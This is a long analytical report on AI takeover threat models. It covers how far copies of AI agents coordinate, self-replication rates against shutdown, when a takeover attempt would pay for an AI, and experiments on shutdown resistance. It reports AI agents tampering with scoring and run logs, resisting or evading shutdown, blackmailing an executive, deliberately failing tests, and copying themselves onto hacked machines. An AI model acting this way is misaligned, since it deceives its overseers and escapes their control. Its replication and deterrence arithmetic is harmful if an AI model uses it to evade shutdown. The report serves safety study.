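Hanson warns that shared values do not produce coordination by themselves, and this applies even to copies that agree on everything that matters. In July, the board's main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The agents were pursuing three broad approaches at once, which were replacing the programs they had to attack, altering the records of their own runs and tampering with the scoring. Even when the attack on Hugging Face was at its height, only about 60 per cent of the board's messages and files were about it.

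The coordinator was never one of the attack's main leaders. It sent agents to look for any connection between Hugging Face's servers and its own target program, and seems to have lost interest when they found none, while the other agents carried on. They diverged because they had read different things and drawn different conclusions about what would work, which can happen even when agents' goals don't conflict.

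Copies can reduce such differences by telling one another what they know, but this takes time and attention. The board grew to about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and one agent set up a separate inbox because the main list had become too long. Agents also did not always follow the rules. When one agent called a pause, another noted that many were ignoring it but decided to keep to it anyway. After the agents began signing messages to prevent impersonation, at least one acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

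Being alike did not protect the agents from error, and it may have made some errors harder to catch. When one agent claimed to have found a pattern in their computers' restarts, others soon refuted it because they had seen restarts that did not fit. But the agents never corrected their mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had found their flags. They had all taken that belief from the same paper, and no agent could see its result after submitting an answer.

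## How fast copies could multiply and act

OpenAI started all the agents that met on the message board in July 2026 and supplied the accelerators they ran on. Copies that multiplied without a developer's help would have to find their own hardware to run on and keep access to it long enough to find more.

### Copying a file and running a copy

A model's weights copy like any other large file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Lambda, a company that rents out accelerators. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could transfer the file in

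(1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (10^10 bits per second) ≈ 1,250 seconds

or about 21 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits a second would need about a day and a half.

Running the model is much harder than copying it. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the older B200s. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the retail price of renting a B300 at $3 an hour, so an eight-chip server would cost $576 a day.

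One loaded set of weights can serve many copies at once, because each time the chips read through the weights, they can do a little work for every copy. But each copy runs more slowly as more of them share the chips. The table gives measurements for K3 from vLLM, Lambda and the Nvidia hardware distributor Openzeka (2026). The last column compares each copy's speed with that of human thinking, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second.

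| Source | Accelerators | Copies at once | Tokens per second for each copy | Compared with human thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 16 GB300s | 1 | 370 | 44 times as fast |
| Openzeka | 8 B300s | 1 | 101 | 12 times as fast |
| Openzeka | 8 B300s | 64 | 27 | 3 times as fast |
| Lambda | 16 B200s | 32 | 9 | About the same |

vLLM reached 370 tokens a second with a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead, so that K3 only has to check the guesses. Openzeka found that this trick backfires in a crowd. With 64 copies, it cut each one's speed from 27 tokens a second to 11. Whoever controls the chips has to choose between a few fast copies and many slow ones.

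Openzeka's figures imply that 10,000 B300s could run 80,000 copies, while Lambda's imply that 10,000 B200s could run 20,000. Much of the gap arises because Openzeka's requests began with about 128 tokens and Lambda's with 8,192. Agents build up long records on long tasks, so Lambda's figure is probably the better guide. However, better-connected chips can run many more copies at once. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, which replays real coding sessions, a B300 system handled about 7 sessions at once at 76 tokens a second each. A system of GB300s, which Nvidia links closely together in racks, handled about 171 at the same speed.

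These figures make the first step of Cotra's scenario more plausible. At Lambda's rate, a hidden group of 1,000 agents would need about 500 B200s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. Even if one B200 does the work of three H100s, the group would use less than 0.1 per cent of the company's capacity. OpenAI's own models may be larger than K3, but even with twice the hardware the group would use under 0.2 per cent. A million agents would be impossible to hide, because they would need about 86 per cent of the company's capacity.

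Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its computing power. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for computing power is growing faster than supply. If so, few accelerators will be idle, and hidden copies will slow down somebody's paid work, which gives the owner a reason to investigate.

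### When a group of copies grows

People will also be shutting copies down. Epidemiologists describe a similar race with the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one patient infects. For AI systems, it is the average number of new footholds that a running copy gains before somebody shuts it down. A foothold here means a computer on which another copy can run. If a copy gains *b* footholds a day and lasts *D* days, the reproduction number is

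*R* = *b* × *D*

The group grows if *R* is above one and dies out if *R* is below one. The table starts with 100 copies and follows them for ten rounds. Each round consists of the copies that the previous round started.

| Footholds gained per day | Days before shutdown | Reproduction number | Copies in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | About 5,770 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1, so probably none |
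| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | About 5,770 |

Tripling the copies' skill has the same effect as tripling the time before shutdown, so defenders can offset any gain in skill by finding copies proportionately sooner. To keep *R* below one, they have to shut the average copy down within 1/*b* days, which is two days if a copy gains a foothold every other day and one hour if it gains 24 a day. Defenders may also have little time to improve. A copy that lasts three days gains its footholds, on average, halfway through that period, so the ten rounds in the first row take only about 15 days.

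Whether a small group of copies survives also depends on luck. If footholds come at random, the line of descent from a single copy with an *R* of 1.5 still has about a 42 per cent chance of dying out. With ten such copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 1 in 6,000. A shutdown in the first days is therefore far more valuable than one a few weeks later.

The formula assumes that each copy's fate is independent, which may not be true. Once investigators know what traces one copy leaves, they can search for the same traces elsewhere, and *D* falls for the whole group at once. The whole group can also become more skilled. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a test in which small models left notes for later copies. The models' success rate at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45 per cent in the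 first generation to as much as 84 per cent.

In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Copies that last nine days can keep their numbers steady even if each gains only one new foothold in that time.

### What replication tests have found

In late 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open models could launch working copies of themselves on a computer they already had access to. One succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts and the other in 90 per cent. The next year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests for the separate skills that replication requires. None of the seven leading models tested had all of these skills, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They were good at dealing with companies that rent out computing power, but struggled to install copies on those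 companies' computers and to keep their access.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps together. The Palisade Research team told each agent to break into a computer and leave a working model running there. The targets were deliberately easy, with a single flaw each and no further defences. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused, which were more than half of GPT-5.4's runs.

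| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought the trend was the new part. But the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open model, instead of copying themselves. A plot that recruited this way would gain members with different weights and perhaps different goals.

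The Qwen models copied their own weights. One that fits on a single accelerator succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. In a longer trial, it spread to three machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each new copy attacked the next machine without human help. At that pace, it could spread to almost 27 machines a day if it never failed and never ran out of easy targets.

A more varied network slowed the spread a great deal. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. The worm used an open model small enough for one accelerator. Infected machines that were too weak to run the model sent their questions to machines that could. Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm reached 20.4 machines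 on average, through as many as seven generations. If it grew steadily from one copy to about 21, then

*b* = ln(21.4) / 7 ≈ 0.44 footholds per copy per day

and defenders would have had a little over two days to find each copy. The real rate was probably higher at first and lower once the easy targets had run out.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) split a small model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, about a twentieth of the speed of human thinking. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, the open model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if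 they keep improving at the same rate, and think the number of copies of a self-copying model on household devices would double in a matter of days.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects the objections. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. They had told the models to spread and left the devices accessible without a login. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman themselves describe the result as an upper bound on success in the real world.

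The 2026 tests measured what models can do when told to replicate, not whether they would try unprompted. On the second question, Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models attempted to copy themselves when they came under pressure while running a cluster of machines. The bigger gap for estimating *R* is that nobody in the 2026 tests was trying to shut the copies down, so the results give a rough idea of *b* on weak targets but no idea of *D*.

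Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that trigger one of its main sets of safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer treats it as a reason to hold back a release.

### Weights that anyone can download

OpenAI controlled the weights of the research model behind most of the July attack, so it could stop all use of the model after the incident. Moonshot AI cannot do that with K3, because anyone may already have downloaded the weights. *Kimi K3*, the page Moonshot AI published with the weights, reports that K3 scores 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computer work. GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which joined the July attack, scores 88.8. K3 scores higher than Sol on some other tests and lower on others.

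Better security at AI companies can stop an unreleased model from sending its weights elsewhere, but it can't contain a model that is already public. A copy of a public model may not need to send its weights to a new machine. Some agents in the Palisade tests decided to download the weights from Hugging Face instead, without the researchers suggesting it. Defenders who watched only for large transfers out of an infected machine would have missed this.

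With public models, containment depends on finding the copies. K3's size helps, because few places outside data centres have a server that can run it. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same file size, according to Spheron, another company that rents out accelerators. Small models can run in many more places, which makes their copies harder to find. They are less capable, though that may soon change, and they run extremely slowly on the cheapest devices. A thousand copies at a twentieth of human thinking speed would together produce about as many words as 50 people.

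### How fast the copies work

Words per minute may overstate how fast AI models work, because they often write a great deal to get a task done. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour. A copy of K3 that needed as many would take between one and ten hours at 27 tokens a second, or between 5 and 45 minutes at 370 tokens a second. So a copy that shares a server with many others might be slower than a skilled person, while a copy with a server to itself might be about 13 times as fast. Either could also work 24 hours a day, three times as long as someone who works eight.

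Organisations can take hours to respond to an attack on their own systems. On 19 July 2026, about five and a half hours passed between the first alert and OpenAI beginning to stop its tests. An AI thinking 44 times as fast as a human could do about ten days' worth of human thinking in that time. Courts usually need longer. A US federal court can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days, and a full trial can take years. Armies can move quickly once they know whom to fight, as when loyal Moroccan troops defeated Oufkir's coup within a day. They would need longer to establish that an AI attack had begun and which computers to seize.

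Repairing software is slower still. In 2017, the WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of computers through a known flaw, even though a fix had been available for months. Guan and colleagues' worm could read published warnings, so it exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, working out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users.

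### Steps that faster thinking does not shorten

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 40 go on thinking and 60 on waiting for parts, deliveries or other people. Thinking 50 times faster cuts the 40 days to less than one, but the project still takes about 61 days. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

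which here is 1.64. Infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 1.67. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

It suggests that speed would help an attempt most at the beginning. Breaking into a computer is nearly all thinking and typing, so *f* is close to 1. The later steps in Cotra's path, in which AI systems gain control of weapons and factories, involve a lot of physical work and many human decisions.

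Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, examined such bottlenecks in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He imagined millions of copies of a model that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Cells and animals would still grow at their own pace, and hardware would still take time to build. Some questions can't be settled without new data, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change would also slow progress. Amodei expected biology to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is about ten times the normal pace, even with a workforce far larger and faster than today's.

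He expected AI systems to find ways around many of the bottlenecks over time, for example by designing laboratory experiments that replace slower animal trials. Such shortcuts would also help AI systems plotting to seize power, if they had years to develop them.

Amodei was describing AI systems that work openly and within the law. A secret group of them could ignore planning rules, safety trials and other people's property. But it would have to conceal its orders and experiments, and it could not ask for help as freely. If it ordered a thousand tonnes of steel, it would wait as long as any other buyer, and the supplier may want to know who the customer is.

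Winning people over may be the hardest step to speed up. A copy can write to an officer in seconds, but the officer may need weeks to decide whether to trust the sender. Copies could save time by approaching thousands of officers at once, which no human plotter can do. But every one of those officers could inform on the plot, so moving faster would only concentrate the risk of exposure into fewer days.

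### Whether defenders' AI systems cancel the advantage

Defenders also have fast AI systems and, as long as people remain in charge, far more hardware to run them on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. In the earlier example, where a copy gained half a foothold a day, *R* would fall from 1.5 to about 0.02 if monitoring led to a shutdown within an hour instead of three days. The copies would then have to gain footholds 48 times as fast to keep their numbers steady.

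For that to work, the monitors must be able to stop a copy without waiting for a person. This is less drastic than arresting an officer on suspicion, because a copy stopped by mistake can resume from its saved state. If a company runs 10,000 copies a day and its monitors wrongly stop 0.1 per cent of them, ten copies lose a little time. Few companies would let a monitor cut the power to a whole data centre on the same evidence, so the strongest responses will probably still need a person's approval.

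AI systems can also repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm to do this, and dividing networks into isolated parts to slow any spread. But even if a model writes a fix in minutes, a hospital has to check that the fix won't break its equipment before installing it. The Firefox attacks exploited this kind of delay. Every defender also has to pay for protection, while a worm that runs on stolen computers can spread to each new machine for free.

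A company that watches its own accelerators closely could therefore cancel much of the advantage of speed, unless the attackers have corrupted its monitors. But owners of household devices such as TV boxes are unlikely to monitor them or notice that they have slowed down. If a TV box ran unattended for a year, a copy on it that gained only one foothold a month would have a reproduction number of 12.

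## Does indifference to deletion remove deterrence?

A colonel planning a coup knows that he may lose his career, his freedom or his life if it fails. If AI systems are indifferent to deletion, they might try to take power at odds that hardly any colonel would accept, because a copy that is caught and deleted may lose nothing that matters to it.

### What failed plotters lose

According to an article in the Denver Gazette, presidents who try and fail to grab extra powers in a democracy usually lose office, as Peru's Pedro Castillo did in 2022 and South Korea's Yoon Suk Yeol did in 2025. Courts send other plotters to prison. The American accomplices of Christian Malanga, who led a failed coup in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2024, received life sentences. Where no independent court could stop them, rulers have had plotters shot immediately or tried by military tribunals.

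Some plotters escape into exile, as eight Turkish soldiers did when they flew to Greece by helicopter after the July 2016 coup failed. A state can also punish people the plotter loves. Oufkir died on the day his coup in Morocco failed, and the king then kept Oufkir's widow and children in prison or under house arrest for almost two decades.

These threats don't stop every plot. The 471 coup attempts Singh studied went ahead despite them, and about half failed. Some plotters probably overestimated their chances, and others may have expected to lose everything even if they stayed loyal.

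### When an attempt pays

Suppose a plotter values success at *V*, failure at *F* and staying loyal at *S*. An attempt with a chance *p* of success is worth *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average, which is more than *S* only if

*p* > (*S* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*)

The officer in Singh's coordination game had to pick a side in a coup already under way. Here the plotter can also leave things as they are. *V* is 100 throughout the table.

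| Plotter | Staying loyal (*S*) | Failure (*F*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer with a decent career who would face a firing squad | 40 | −100 | 70% |
| Officer who expects the regime to arrest him next week | −60 | −100 | 20% |
| AI system that gains nothing from failure but does not suffer from it | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| The same AI system, if its developer will soon replace it | 5 | 0 | 5% |
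| The same AI system, if it trusts an offer worth 70 | 70 | 0 | 70% |

Removing the fear of death lowers the chance of success needed to justify an attempt from 70 to 40 per cent. That is a large drop, but worse odds would still deter the system. The value of staying loyal matters even more in these examples. A system that expected almost nothing from staying loyal would make an attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success, while one with a good enough offer would be as cautious as the officer.

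*S* also includes the value of waiting for a better moment. Suppose an AI system expects its chance of success to reach 80 per cent next year. If it is certain to be running then with the same goals, waiting is worth 80, so it will not act today with a lower chance of success. If it expects only a one-in-four chance of lasting that long, waiting is worth 20, and a 20 per cent chance today is enough. Developers who replace their models often may therefore provoke early attempts, most of which would fail and warn people. But allowing many such attempts would be dangerous, because twenty independent attempts at 5 per cent each have about a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

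### When failure costs every copy

If a system cares only about some result in the world, the failure of one copy might be worth 39 to it and loyalty 40, because the other copies carry on pursuing that result. A chance of success below 2 per cent would then be enough to make an attempt worthwhile. This is the worst case for deterrence, and it explains how Shulman's superorganisms could accept the deletion of their members.

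The bar rises if people respond to one copy's failure by retraining every copy. If nothing then pursues the goal, *F* drops from 39 to 0 and the bar rises to 40 per cent. If the retrained copies work against the old goal, *F* might be as low as −100, and the bar would be 70 per cent, the same as the officer's. So copies with a shared goal have a reason to restrain one another, much as a plotter may hold back for the sake of his family.

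Copies with self-referring goals have no such reason. A copy that cares only about its own run, and is about to finish it, would ignore what happens to the others. The July agents that gave up runs they already thought worthless fit this pattern. Even copies with a shared goal would need nearly perfect discipline, since one mistake could expose them all. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of badly misjudging its odds, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent.

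A threat also deters only if someone can carry it out. Nobody can retrain every copy of a model with public weights, such as Kimi K3, so if one copy tried to seize power and failed, the others might face few consequences.

### What a model might want to preserve

So far, *F* has been an assumption. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued years ago that AI systems would not be indifferent to shutdown, because a system has a better chance of achieving almost any goal if it keeps running. If they are right, a system would resist shutdown even without fearing death, just as a person who doesn't love money still needs some to travel.

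Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds a gap in the argument that AI systems will resist shutdown because survival helps them achieve their goals. A system may have several goals, including respecting people's wishes, and survival could help with one without helping with all of them. To support the fear of a catastrophe, the argument would have to show that systems would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would be disastrous, but a disaster would defeat many of the goals a system might have.

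Thorstad also discusses Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad's counterexample is his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running unless somebody asks it to stop.

It is also unclear what survival would mean for a model. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" in one particular way, such as "I am my weights" or "I am this running process". The dialogues contained no wishes or plans. They then asked the models to approve or reject changes. The first column of figures shows how much refusals rose when a change would end whatever the model had learned to call "I". The other columns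 show the share of answers that approved a shutdown, depending on what would take over the work.

| What "I" means | Rise in refusals to end it | Approves shutdown if an identical copy takes over | Approves shutdown if an unrelated model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 45 points | 74% | 18% |
| The current run | 52 points | 11% | 5% |
| The model family | 27 points | 74% | 28% |
| The goal | 8 points | 95% | 52% |
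| The preferences | 24 points | 84% | 13% |
| No such training | – | 47% | 58% |

A threat to end one copy would therefore matter a lot to a model that identifies with its current run and very little to one that identifies with its goal. A model that identifies with its weights would be threatened by the deletion of every copy of them. Before such training, the models called an identical copy "me" less than 1 per cent of the time, so we can't assume that a model accepts deletion merely because it has copies.

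The four groups of models trained to see themselves as able to exist in several places at once also approved copying themselves in 42 to 53 per cent of answers, against 15 per cent before training, even though the copy would do no useful work. A self-image that makes a model indifferent to its own shutdown may make it more willing to copy itself. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, so they might act differently with real tools, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

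*Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that a safe superintelligence must have no wish to preserve itself. Such a system would not seize power to survive. But if it wanted to change the world in a dangerous way, the threat of deletion would not deter it, so the proposal is safe only if the system's goals are also safe.

### What shutdown tests found in 2025

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research's 2025 experiments, which Thorstad reviews. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models saw a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate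 fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar but stricter test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure.

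| What Gemini 2.5 Pro read | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A warning, and an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown placed above the maths task and an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with the added news that the model itself would be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model. All three complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. A model that feared deletion should have resisted a later shutdown just as much. Gemini's reasoning also often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle, so it may have resisted partly because it treated the message as part of a game.

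Critics in the discussion below the post accepted the data but were not reassured by it. One argued that a model could be dangerous without a lasting wish to survive, because each copy could work out afresh that staying on would help with its task. Copies with different goals might all resist shutdown for this reason. The reply was that if a sentence in the instructions can outweigh such reasoning, the problem is much easier to manage than a goal the model carries from one task to the next. The test can't settle this, because it involved only short tasks with explicit instructions.

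Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, also from 2025, tried to separate a threat to the model from a threat to its goal. In a fictional company, each of 16 models read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In one version, the model had the goal of serving American interests, which its replacement would not share. In another, the model had no set goal and its replacement had the same priorities. For each of four models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which it blackmailed the executive.

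| Model | Replacement that would drop its goal | Replacement with the same priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 3.7 behaved as if their goal mattered but their own survival didn't. Opus 4 and Gemini tried to prevent their replacement even when it didn't threaten their goal, although Anthropic could not tell whether they wanted to survive, reasoned badly or distrusted the emails. A commentary by the legal research group LawAI suggests that the models' behaviour is best understood as a response to the incentives that the threat created, whatever the models may or may not experience. In the decision rule, news of a replacement lowers *S*, so blackmail becomes worthwhile.

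Anthropic had deliberately removed the harmless options, so these percentages do not predict how often a model would blackmail somebody in a real workplace. They may not be an upper limit either, because when Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it decided the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it decided it was a test.

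### What newer models do

Newer models do much better on that scenario. But Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other failures and found several. In 11 of 20 trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a fictional training run it objected to, for reasons unrelated to its own survival.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models without asking them whether they wanted to survive, since training may have taught them to say no. Each model saw the same comparison of two AI systems twice, once in the role of the old system and once as the proposed replacement. A model showed bias if it argued for keeping the old system in the first role and for replacing it in the second. Most of the models did so in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios. GPT-5.2 did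 so in 61 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5 per cent.

Some of these models may simply have argued for the role they were assigned. Sonnet 4.5's low score is also ambiguous, because in a separate test the model agreed to be replaced even by models with worse results. In two versions of a Qwen model, the bias shrank by 9 to 17 points when the researchers described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system. This agrees with Hao and Ho's finding that a shutdown matters less to many models if something they count as themselves continues.

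A later experiment, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also recorded what models did with tools. It put 15 models into 142 simulated jobs in which the right decision would shut down, replace, restrict or retrain the agent making it. Agents resisted in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs. The rate was 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is too much variation to support a general claim that AI systems do or do not mind these outcomes. In about a third of the runs where agents resisted, the agent promised to take the required step but never did.

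Several of their comparisons bear directly on deterrence:

- When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which it blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent. So the severity of the loss did matter to many agents.
- Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of runs if a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, and in 5 per cent if it would not.
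- Telling agents that somebody would review their decision made no significant difference to how often they blocked the outcome. Fear of discovery restrains human plotters, but it did little here, though a review is a mild threat.

Agents often resisted for reasons other than their own survival. An agent that had to erase its own memory resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent if the memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. Agents defended an ordinary software tool against a cost cut at least as often as they defended themselves. In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models protected other models. Zhang and colleagues found that the reasons resisting agents gave involved their own fate in 37 per cent of cases and the task in 30 per cent. Softening the threat reduced resistance based on the agent's fate but not resistance based on the task.

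OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an internal model, doing real work as a researcher's assistant, had read in a chat that a system update would shut down its current run. It considered setting up an outside program to restart itself, but dropped the idea and wrote handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing key, which it used to move itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not count this as misalignment, but warned that a habit of preparing for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

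### Giving AI systems something to lose

If threats work only on some models, people could try to raise *S* instead. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes doing this by law. It argues that people and AI systems with conflicting goals are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace to attacking each other.

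Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack 1, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 2 to the value of peace, each side gets 5 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it. Peace can now last, as long as each side expects the other to keep it.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little for human safety because it would not let AI systems trade. Salib and Goldstein base their argument on human safety, whether or not AI systems have any welfare to protect.

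Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that a company could, without a new law, reward early schemers for revealing themselves and helping their developers. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris define early schemers as AI systems that conspire against people but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. By the decision rule, the offer has to be worth more than *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F*. With *V* at 100 and *F* at 0, that is 10 for a system with a 10 per cent chance of success and 90 for one with a 90 per cent chance. Stastny and colleagues accordingly expect that systems strong enough to win would turn such deals down.

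A small share of resources might still be enough to satisfy some systems. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that a system may value each extra share of the universe's resources less than the last. If a thousandth of them gave it 95 per cent of what it could want, it would do better to accept that thousandth than to attempt a takeover with a 90 per cent chance of success, and people would keep nearly everything. A system that wanted as much as possible without limit would not accept. The offer would also have to suit the model, since one that cares only about its current run gains nothing from a promise to store its weights.

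AI systems do not need feelings to make deals. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research explains that they need only act as though they can make deals. Deterrence does not require feelings either, because it works on anything that changes its behaviour when the consequences change.

### Promises that a model can trust

An offer raises *S* only to the extent that the AI system trusts it. If the system that expects 5 from staying loyal receives an offer worth 70, but gives it a 20 per cent chance of being genuine, loyalty is worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 5, or 18. The system would still attempt a takeover with a 20 per cent chance of success, whereas it would need a 70 per cent chance if it trusted the offer completely.

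AI systems have good reasons to doubt promises made to them. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden describes how vulnerable AI systems are to deception, because people control so much of what these systems can know. A human informer can ask a lawyer to read the agreement, or flee abroad if the government breaks its word, but a model has only the information its developer gives it, and the developer could retrain it after getting its help.

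Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that people routinely lie to models in tests. Every shutdown and replacement experiment described above involved such a lie. A model that has learned about these tests in training has reason to treat a generous offer as another test.

Finnveden proposes that companies publish a policy on when they will be honest with AI systems, so that they can keep using deception in tests without making every serious offer worthless. Others have suggested an independent foundation that would hold the money and pay what a company had promised, so that a model would not have to trust the company. Both ideas would be more convincing if companies started early, since later models could learn from their training data whether people had kept their word. But a developer could fake that record too. Højmark and colleagues changed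 what o3 believed about its grader just by training it on invented documents.

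## What readable weights and repeatable tests reveal

People control what a model reads and learns, which makes their promises hard for it to trust. That control also lets them examine the model more closely than any ruler could examine a general, by recording its internal activity and testing exact copies of it in staged situations. What they find in one copy applies to the others in the same circumstances, and unless the weights are public, they can withdraw every copy with one decision.

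### From lists of numbers to a claim about motives

A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers. Its layers of calculation rewrite the list in turn, and the last layer produces the next token. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. Developers can save them exactly, but a person would learn nothing by looking at them.

One way to interpret activations is to collect them from texts where the answer is already known, such as honest and dishonest replies, and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. This method finds only what researchers thought to look for. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks each activation into a few entries from a large dictionary of learned patterns. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how these entries are unnamed, so a person or a model must examine the texts in which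 an entry is most active and name what those texts have in common. The name may not fit other texts.

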